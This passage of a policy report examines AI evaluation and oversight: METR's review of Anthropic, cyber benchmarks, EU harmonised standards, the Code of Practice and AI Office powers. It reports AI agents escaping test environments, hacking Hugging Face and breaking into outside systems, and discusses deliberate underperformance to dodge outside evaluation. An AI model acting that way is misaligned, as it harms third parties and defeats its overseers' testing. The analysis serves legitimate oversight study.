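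With this access, METR could publish less of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore got a better-informed opinion than in October but could examine less of the evidence for it.

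Access can also affect what the company itself finds. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases like the break-ins described above and found three. While collecting material for METR, its staff discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Defenders reply that a regulator can reduce such differences without prescribing the tests, by setting minimum conditions and requiring testers to disclose the conditions they worked under. Access is already becoming more regular. Akinai (2026), in the Japanese *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get company computers, desks and nearly the same internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic also said it would have no veto over the risk analysis they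 publish. But people with equal access can contribute very unequally, as they did in the Gray Swan contest, so a regulator would still do better to divide the work among several independent teams.

### Rates from different exercises

Critics also object that success rates from different assessments mean little when compared. The security company Irregular tested two of the models that UK AISI tested on Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of tasks on real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks.

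| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (UK AISI) | 0% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy (Irregular) | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium (Irregular) | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard (Irregular) | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite (Irregular) | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's hacking results were perfect, fairly good or a complete failure, depending on the row of the table. The size of the improvement also varied: the newer model solved four and a half times as many of the easy FrontierCyber tasks as the older one, but twice as many of the medium ones. It also did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the labels don't rank the tasks by how difficult they are for a model.

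The table also provides an answer to the objection. Wherever the two models differ, GPT-6 Astra is ahead, and two groups of testers found this using different tasks. A regulator can use the direction of such results even though the percentages don't match, provided that each group tested both models under its own unchanged conditions. This is possible because both groups included an older model in every exercise. If UK AISI had tested only GPT-6.2 Astra and Irregular only GPT-5.6 Sol, their results would have been almost useless for judging which was better at hacking.

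### What a clean result is worth

When testers find nothing, the model may be safe or the test may have been too short. Only one of the 43 July runs led to the attack on the software project. If the true rate were one in 43, a team would have a 79% chance of missing the attack in ten runs, and would need 127 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Some behaviour also takes longer to appear than a test lasts. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before using the model more widely as an agent within the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Long-running tasks with network access worried the company, and they were difficult to test thoroughly in so short a time. The paper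 concludes that testing before release is necessary, but that control should rest mainly on releasing models in stages, monitoring what they do and renewing permission to use them.

Defenders of expert assessment can accept this, because a good assessor doesn't rely on a clean result alone. METR's October conclusion rested mainly on what the models could not yet do. But a model may do better with a larger token budget. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. Readers at least know the limit under which that result was obtained, whereas a report that experts "found no problems" gives them no such condition.

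### Assessments that answer the company's own question

Expert work inside a company can also narrow until it covers only what the company's policy or the regulator requires, though the evidence for this is thinner than for the other objections. In the May review, METR found that Anthropic's argument covered the full automation of research but not the danger that AI might greatly speed up research well before then. The 24-hour review is another possible example, as a company can complete it on time and learn little about problems that take a week to appear. Both cases show how a reasonable-sounding question can leave out part of the risk, but neither proves that Anthropic was mainly trying to satisfy a rule.

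Outside assessors can correct this if they bring their own threat models, as METR did when it pointed out the missing scenario. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the staff and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and doubts that it is independent enough. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a centre with some of those employees, connections that might require an accountant to decline an audit.

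METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. But Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, and readers can't know how METR would have written it if Anthropic had no veto.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing, because there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could check. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while the evidence consists of judgements that outsiders cannot examine, and wants companies to publish more of it. But some of the evidence METR found most useful shows how AI speeds up AI research. If Anthropic is right that publishing this evidence would help other developers move faster, doing so would increase the risk that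 METR was asked to assess.

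## EU harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems

UK AISI and METR examine a few dozen models from a handful of companies. The EU AI Act also covers many more ordinary systems, such as software that ranks job candidates or scores loan applicants, and no team of experts could spend weeks on each. For these "high-risk" systems, EU lawmakers chose the method they already used for products such as toys and lifts. The law sets general requirements, private standards bodies write the technical detail, and in most cases the company that makes the system checks that it complies.

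### How a high-risk system reaches the market

The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means coping with errors and unexpected inputs. Other requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and instructions for customers. The Act does not specify how accurate a recruitment program must be, for example, so a company has to work out what a regulator would accept.

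Harmonised standards should remove much of the guesswork from compliance. Recognised standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A company that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat it as meeting the requirements the standard covers. Using the standards is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution meets the requirements.

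Before selling the system, the company needs a conformity assessment. It either does the assessment itself or, for some systems, goes to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

| System | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses on the Act's list, except biometrics | Hiring, credit scoring, school admissions | The company itself |
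| Biometrics | Picking out faces in a crowd | The company, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Safety components of regulated products | AI in a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

A company that sells hiring software never needs a notified body, even if it follows none of the harmonised standards. For biometric systems, whether a company may assess itself depends on the standards, so it has to use a notified body until the Commission has cited the relevant ones. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component to a product does not automatically require a notified body. The manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the law covering the product allows it.

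If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write the technical rules itself. These rules, called common specifications, give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A company that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

### The work of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission requested standards from them in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4 and more than a year before the AI Act became law.

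| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards |
| 30 April 2025 | Original deadline for the standards |
| 30 October 2025 | First draft goes out for public comment |
| 27 July 2026 | Law postponing the high-risk duties takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | Date on which most high-risk duties would have begun |
| 14 October 2026 | First harmonised standard takes effect |

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the main problems had been the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, because the Commission had judged it unsuitable for the Act. One reason was that ISO's management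 standards treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people. For example, hiring software can reject qualified women without threatening its owner's objectives.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure. A draft normally goes through a public enquiry, where any interested party can comment, and then a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would skip the vote if the enquiry went well and deal with the comments in the standard's next version. The law firm CMS reported that a smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members had warned that this could undermine consensus.

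The first standard to benefit from the shorter procedure was EN 18286, on quality management. When its enquiry opened, seven weeks late, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* listed January 2027 as the publication date. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The procedure probably helped, although the January date was only a forecast.

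Most of the other standards were still drafts in July 2026, when the Luxembourg government published Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). It lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment. The risk management draft went out for enquiry in May.

EN 18286 took legal effect about eleven and a half months after its enquiry opened. At the same pace, the risk management standard would take effect around the end of April 2027. The rules for hiring and credit systems now apply from 2 December 2027, so a standard whose enquiry opens after mid-December 2026 would take effect too late. These estimates extrapolate from a single standard, and the technical standards may well provoke more disagreement.

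### Methods instead of pass marks

The only harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, is about quality management systems, meaning organisations' internal procedures for tasks such as design, testing and handling complaints. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* describes it as covering how an organisation establishes, implements, maintains and improves such a system. The standard supports the article of the Act that requires these procedures. It does not include tests of AI systems, so a company that follows it still has to show by other means that its product is accurate.

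The planned testing standards appear to be mainly about methods. One draft concerns "evaluation methods" for computer vision, and the international committee on AI is preparing similar documents for language processing and for classification (sorting items into categories). The cybersecurity draft contains "specifications", and the bias draft contains "measures and requirements". None of the titles mentions a minimum score. A requirement without a number can still be strict, for instance if it obliges a company to test with data from every group of people the system will judge.

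The Act itself requires companies to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. They must also declare the system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use. Companies therefore set their own thresholds, although a regulator can challenge a threshold as inappropriate.

Two companies might sell software that rejects unsuitable job applicants, with one company allowing it to wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants and the other allowing 20%. A standard that specifies only how to measure this error would let both companies pass. It would still let employers compare the two error rates, provided that both companies had tested on similar applicants.

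A single limit for everyone would be hard to justify. A warehouse with 500 qualified applicants for five jobs will reject nearly all of them whatever software it uses, while a hospital that is short of nurses needs almost every qualified applicant it can get. JTC 21's main drafts cover AI systems in general, so any limit in them would have to suit many uses besides hiring.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards favours fixed protocols. It calls for reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements that concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. This approach makes sense for measuring accuracy but is harder to apply to cybersecurity. The Act names threats such as poisoned training data and inputs crafted to mislead a model, and a fixed list of such attacks would soon be out of date, as CAISI's hijacking experiment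 showed. A standard could instead require attacks written for the system under test, but the results would then depend on the attackers' skill, and the checklist discourages standards from regulating skill.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of changes to EU digital law, because companies would otherwise have had to comply in August 2026 without standards. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available for the listed uses, and twelve months after for regulated products. The proposal also set final dates by which the rules would apply even if the support never came.

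The European Parliament preferred fixed dates because companies could plan for them. It adopted this position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law sets 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, 16 months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed both as the latest possible dates.

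Fixed dates also shifted the risk of late standards to companies. Under the proposal, companies would normally have had at least six months with the standards before the duties began. The final law starts the duties for hiring software on 2 December 2027, even if the accuracy standard appears the week before or not at all. The legislators asked the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, but set no consequence for failing to do so.

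The delay also exempts more systems. If a company lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must eventually comply.

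The European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. The standards missed their own deadline by more than a year, and none had legal effect on the day most of the high-risk duties should have begun. Standard-setting is slow in other fields too. *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, from the German workplace safety body KAN, reports that the Commission counts slow standard-setting among the ten biggest barriers in the single market.

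The Commission could have written its own rules, known as common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage and might issue guidance instead, because it valued the consensus that standards bodies reach between industry and society. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would also have raised difficulties, such as an unresolved copyright question that the Swedish trade board, Kommerskollegium, identifies in *Common Specifications*.

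The delay probably does less damage to a standard about procedures than it would to a benchmark. A rule that a company must check its training data for bias is as useful in 2027 as it was in 2023, whereas hacking tests from 2023 would be almost useless by then. The delay mainly harms people who apply for jobs or loans before the Act's high-risk requirements start to protect them.

### Certainty, one market and small firms

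The main argument for harmonised standards is legal certainty. A company required to provide "appropriate" accuracy can be sued or fined over what that word means, and a cited standard greatly reduces that risk. Companies still wanted the standards after years of delay, which suggests that they value this protection.

Standards also help keep the EU a single market. Without them, regulators in Spain and Poland might reach different conclusions about the same credit-scoring system. The presumption of conformity applies in every member state, so a company can prepare one set of evidence.

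In principle, small firms stand to gain most from harmonised standards, because they can't afford to develop and defend their own interpretation of the law. The legislators expect standards to lower small firms' costs, and have asked for further standards that combine the Act's requirements with those of existing product laws. Small firms are also represented in the drafting through their association, Small Business Standards, which chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But a standard helps only those small firms that can obtain it and have the staff to follow it.

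### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that, in a survey of the committee's working groups, more than half of the experts were from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or were independent. This is weak evidence, because the Commission has no official figures and the membership list doesn't include employers. An "independent" consultant may have technology companies as clients. The committee's code of conduct bars members from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

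The Commission also defends industry's role in principle, arguing that drafting takes technical knowledge and that companies are the standards' main users. That is a fair argument for deciding how to measure error rates. It is less persuasive for the draft on bias, because engineers have no special authority to decide how large a difference between men's and women's results is tolerable, or whether to leave that decision to each company.

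As a partial counterweight, the EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 for their work on all kinds of standards. Both take part in JTC 21, which seven Commission officials also attend as non-voting observers. Once the Commission has cited a standard, member states and the European Parliament can formally object to it, which can lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation.

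The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open. Her finding concerned the Commission's conduct and doesn't settle whether industry has too much influence in the committee.

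### Who can read them

National standards bodies sell the standards, so people affected by a rule may have to pay to find out what it requires. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because their legal effects make them part of EU law. The Commission accepts this, but only once it has cited a standard. On that reading it must disclose EN 18286 on request, but not the drafts or meeting minutes.

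*CEN and CENELEC's response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025) supports letting people read harmonised standards free of charge while keeping the copyright. That would answer much of the objection for a job applicant who wants to check a rule, but researchers and software firms that want to reproduce the tests may also need permission to copy them. According to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), the Commission has since proposed a new law on standardisation. ANEC supports reform but insists that faster procedures must not weaken transparency or participation.

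### Procedures without results

Standards for procedures can also lead to checkbox compliance, as happened with some Common Criteria certificates. A company can hold the meetings, keep the records and appoint the responsible managers that a quality standard requires, and still sell a program that rejects good applicants. The risk is greater when the company assesses itself, because no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale.

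Defenders of the standards can reply that EN 18286 covers only one of the Act's requirements and that later standards will deal with the product itself. The Commission's insistence on reproducible tests should make this more likely. National authorities can also investigate a system after its release and show that it breaks the law, despite the presumption of conformity. How well this works will depend on whether they can test hiring and credit systems themselves, since a company's paperwork may be in order even if its system does not comply.

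## EU evaluation duties for the most capable AI models

Most companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU will assess their own products. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and the strictest apply to models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Few companies build such models, so the EU can demand far more testing of each one than it could of every program that sorts job applications.

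### What Article 55 asks for

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a model's provider, the company that puts it on the market, to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". To identify and reduce systemic risks, the evaluation must include adversarial testing, which the provider must document. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that come with the most advanced capabilities, such as attacks with biological weapons.

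The requirement for standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art combines a fixed protocol with an adaptive assessment. A protocol is standardised when many testers have agreed to run it in the same way, which takes time. State-of-the-art methods are often too new for testers to have agreed on them. UK AISI's Zero Energy network was one of the hardest hacking tests of 2026, but it was one institute's test and not a standard.

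Adversarial testing makes the phrase even harder to satisfy, because attackers adapt to defences. A provider could run AgentDojo's stored attacks and argue that they are both standardised and adversarial. But CAISI found in its hijacking experiment that stored attacks can badly understate the danger, so the provider would learn little about the risk that the Act requires it to identify.

The phrase "standardised protocols and tools" in Article 55 makes more sense if the standard covers how testers work and leaves open what they ask. Testers could agree to record every setting, keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used in the final test, and report their uncertainty, while choosing new tests for each model. The wording permits this reading but doesn't require it, and the article names no particular protocol or tool.

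### How the Code of Practice fills it in

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplied much of the missing detail. CSET called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, so they have to demonstrate compliance by other means for any of their models with systemic risk.

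Signatories must assess at least four risks: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; people losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines its own tiers, which must be measurable, and decides how much risk is acceptable.

Under the Code, a company runs lighter tests while developing a model, at points it has set in advance, such as each time training has used a certain amount of computation. These tests can be automated benchmarks. Before releasing the model, the company must carry out a full assessment using tests that meet the requirements of the chapter's third appendix.

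### Validity, reproducibility and open-ended testing

Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary suggests ways to show each one. For internal validity, a company can use large enough samples, keep test data out of training, repeat runs and read the logs closely. For external validity, it can document how the test environment differs from the real world. These are only examples, so two companies can meet the same requirement with quite different evidence.

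The main text also requires "open-ended testing", meant to reveal unexpected behaviour and the limits of what a model can do. Such testing is hard to reconcile with reproducibility. A virologist who questions a model for four weeks could not repeat the exercise exactly, because she would already know the answers.

Reproducibility conflicts with open-ended testing mainly when the tests find no problem. A company may show reproducibility by giving the AI Office enough of its data, code and documentation, which another tester can use to repeat any failure the experts found. But if a virologist finds nothing, another expert who follows her records would learn only that the same questions again reveal no problem.

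### Elicitation with no fixed amount of effort

The Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. Evaluators must minimise the risk of underestimating the model, including the risk that it deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study and test it in conditions like its expected use.

The minimum is sensible but leaves a lot to the company, because the company writes the scenario. A few days' work on prompts may be enough if the scenario is a lone amateur with a laptop, but evaluators would need to do far more if it is a criminal group with money and time. Models given a larger token budget did much better on UK AISI's simulated networks, so the choice of scenario can change the result considerably.

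The Code is more precise about model theft. Companies must protect their models from outside attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Common Criteria evaluators similarly work with a defined attacker. The Code could have described the people who misuse models in the same way, which would have given companies a common minimum for testing effort. This description would need revising as tools improved, but would be easier to revise than a list of test questions.

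Besides the qualifications, access and 20 business days described at the start, Appendix 3 calls for enough computing power, staff and engineering help to fix bugs that would make a model look weaker than it is. Evaluators also receive the model's written reasoning and internal signals where appropriate. A single expert could still miss all of a model's serious flaws in 20 business days, as in the earlier invented examples.

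The company sends its results to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must include every result that matters for understanding the risks, how the evaluators scored and elicited the model, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what a test looks like but are too few to check its score, and the AI Office can ask for more. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, though the AI Office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it has an interim version. The Code therefore does not require approval before release, unlike the rules for cars.

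### Outside evaluators

In addition to its own tests, a signatory must have external evaluators test the model. They must be experts on the risk, have experience of evaluating models and protect confidential information. They must also be financially and operationally independent of the company and free to reach their own conclusions. The company must give them the same kind of access, information and time as its own teams, and may not store or analyse their test inputs without permission. This restriction protects the evaluators and also their tests, because a company that kept the inputs could train its next model on them.

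The company must also let outside evaluators test the model for free after release. It must publish its criteria for choosing them and offer them access to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules, and its disclosure policy may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, unless publication would be exceptionally risky.

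That last rule in the Code probably did not cover METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, because the rule protects people who test a released model and METR was reviewing a document. The rule would have mattered to METR, since Anthropic had a veto over the review, though the company did not use it.

The company still chooses the evaluator, as vendors do under Common Criteria, so even an evaluator that meets the Code's definition of independence has a commercial reason to test less thoroughly. The company must explain its choice to the AI Office, but the logs would reveal more about the evaluator's effort.

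### When a company may skip the outside evaluation

One of the Code's two exemptions covers a company that fails to find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, though the Code doesn't specify by how much. The company sets the security conditions itself, and these could be so strict that nobody qualifies. But it has to justify in its Model Report why it used the exemption, so the AI Office can at least ask who applied and why the company turned them down.

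The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference is usually an earlier model from the same company, because the company must have detailed knowledge of it. The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. A model marketed before that date can therefore serve as a reference even if no outsider ever evaluated it, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

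The new model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no change that would materially increase the risk, and if the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", within a negligible margin of error. Small gains in ability are allowed if they don't materially increase the risk. The company then also does not have to give outside testers free access, publish a summary or update its Model Report every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models.

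To qualify for the exemption, the company must test both models on the same questions, with the same scoring, number of attempts and care over elicitation. If it spent a month getting the best out of the old model and an afternoon on the new one, the new model could score lower even though it is more dangerous. Deliberate underperformance by the new model would have the same effect. Contamination usually makes the exemption harder to get, because a newer model is more likely to have seen the questions.

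The exemption also reverses the usual incentive to score high on benchmarks. A company that wants to avoid an outside evaluation benefits from a low score on tests of dangerous skills, which it chooses and runs itself.

Chance also affects whether a new model qualifies. In a hypothetical example, a company compares an old and a new model on five benchmarks of 400 questions each, one of them about hacking. The old model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. The table shows how often the new model would qualify if its score on every benchmark had to be no more than a given margin above the old model's.

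| Margin allowed | New model has the same ability | New model 5 points better at hacking only | New model 5 points better at everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.4% | Almost never |
| 5 points | 75% | 41% | 4% |
| 10 points | Almost always | 94% | 77% |

Without a margin, an equally able model almost always fails, because it needs a lucky result on all five benchmarks. With a margin of 10 points, a model that is better at everything usually passes. Larger benchmarks help. With 10,000 questions each, a margin of 1.5 points would let an equally able model qualify about 95% of the time. The Code requires companies to include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error. This margin should count against the new model and give companies that want the exemption a reason to test more precisely.

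Precision doesn't help if the benchmark is too easy. Two models from the same company could tie even if one were far more dangerous, much as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview tied on several cyber benchmarks. However, the Code requires the benchmarks to be at least state of the art, and a company that knew one model was more dangerous could not use the exemption.

Small increases in capability can also add up if a model that used the exemption later serves as the reference for the next one. After ten such models, the total increase might be large. The Code doesn't expressly rule this out. The AI Office could prevent it by asking companies to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated.

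### How the Commission can run its own evaluation

If a company uses an exemption wrongly or chooses a lenient evaluator, the EU can test the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board. It may hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal testing and safeguards before asking for access to the model.

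The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details. The Commission first adopts a decision specifying the access it needs and the deadline. Access can be limited to an ordinary software connection or extend to the model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, and may include everything the company's own employees can use. The company may not impose technical limits that materially obstruct the evaluation.

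The Commission can also specify how fast the connection must be and how many requests it must handle, which affects what evaluators can find. For example, 127 runs would very probably reveal behaviour as rare as Mythos 5's attack on the software project. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, those runs would take about 81 days one after another, or less than five days if evaluators can do 20 at a time.

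Another provision lets the Commission require the company to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This keeps the tests secret, as in NIST's AITE programme, and prevents the company from seeing which weaknesses the evaluators are looking for. The Commission will then have to keep good records itself, because there will be no company logs to consult if the two sides disagree.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list built from such calls, from the Scientific Panel, or through public procurement. To judge their independence, it considers shared ownership, management, staff or resources, any earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, since that would have excluded many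 of the people who know most about testing these models, whose main clients are companies. The company under evaluation can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the company proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

The regulation sets detailed rules on access and independence but leaves the method to the evaluators, without prescribing tests, sample sizes or pass marks. It also gives them a strong reason to be careful, since the company has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission fines it. The company's outside technical experts may see the evidence in the Commission's file, with few exceptions, and will look for faulty graders, unfair prompts and results they can't repeat.

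In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the Commission can order interim measures before all of this, including keeping a model off the market.

### What the AI Office has done so far

OpenAI voluntarily gave the Commission access to a new model before the Commission had the power to demand it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A Commission spokesman said the EU would ensure that it got access to Anthropic's Mythos, if needed, once its powers took effect.

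The EU began enforcing its evaluation duties for the most capable AI models on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, would advise the office on model testing and evaluation.

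The AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool for checking compliance, with formal powers to follow if these don't resolve its concerns (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). On 24 August it nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access companies give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

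The questions became more pointed after an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models got into outside organisations' systems during tests. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported EU talks with both companies at the end of July. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

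By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents because it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the EU market, and a model under test may not be on the market. The Code, however, tells signatories to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's development.

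In November the Commission asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. No evaluation under Article 92 had become public by then. The requests could still lead to one, since the AI Office may test a model for compliance when a company's information proves insufficient. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as escalating in sequence and predicts that the office's choices in the first months will influence whether companies take the Code seriously.

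### Should outside evaluation be compulsory?

While the experts were drafting the Code, industry respondents asked them to encourage outside assessment but not require it. Civil society groups welcomed the requirement.

The events of 2026 strengthened the industry position, but they are a better argument for strict security rules than for excluding outside evaluators. These evaluators need versions of a model with few safeguards, and every extra copy or connection adds a risk. The Code acknowledges that deeper access can create security risks. Outsiders had run or built the tests in which Claude models attacked a software project and broke into companies' systems. But companies' own tests can fail in the same way, as OpenAI's did.

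The supply of evaluators is a more serious problem. If ten companies each release six models a year that need outside evaluation for all four listed risks, and each risk takes one team 20 business days, the work comes to 4,800 team-days a year, or about 22 teams working full time for 220 days. Few people have the necessary skills, and the companies employ many of them. If demand exceeds supply, companies will either rely on the exemption for those that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one, or hire evaluators who barely qualify. Unlike voluntary arrangements, however, a legal duty gives evaluators a reason to hire and train more people, so the number of teams could grow.

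Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine non-public evidence without any legal obligation, which is a considerable achievement for a voluntary system. But a company can end voluntary access whenever it chooses, and the companies most likely to refuse it are those with something to hide or under pressure to release quickly.

Outsiders have also found mistakes that companies missed, as METR did when it looked at Anthropic's staff survey. People rarely find this kind of mistake in their own work, though one company's experience doesn't prove that compulsory evaluation is worth its cost everywhere.

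AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary, expected the Code to make companies' practices safer. Some campaigners now think it relies too much on the companies. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results, and to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

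The Code requires outside evaluation but lets each company decide first whether a model is exempt, using benchmarks that it runs itself. A company that keeps releasing similar models could comply with few outside evaluations. How much the requirement achieves therefore depends on how carefully the AI Office checks claims of similarity. The Office could check them with little effort by rerunning a company's benchmarks on both models under the same conditions.

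### Is a moving "state of the art" precise enough to enforce?

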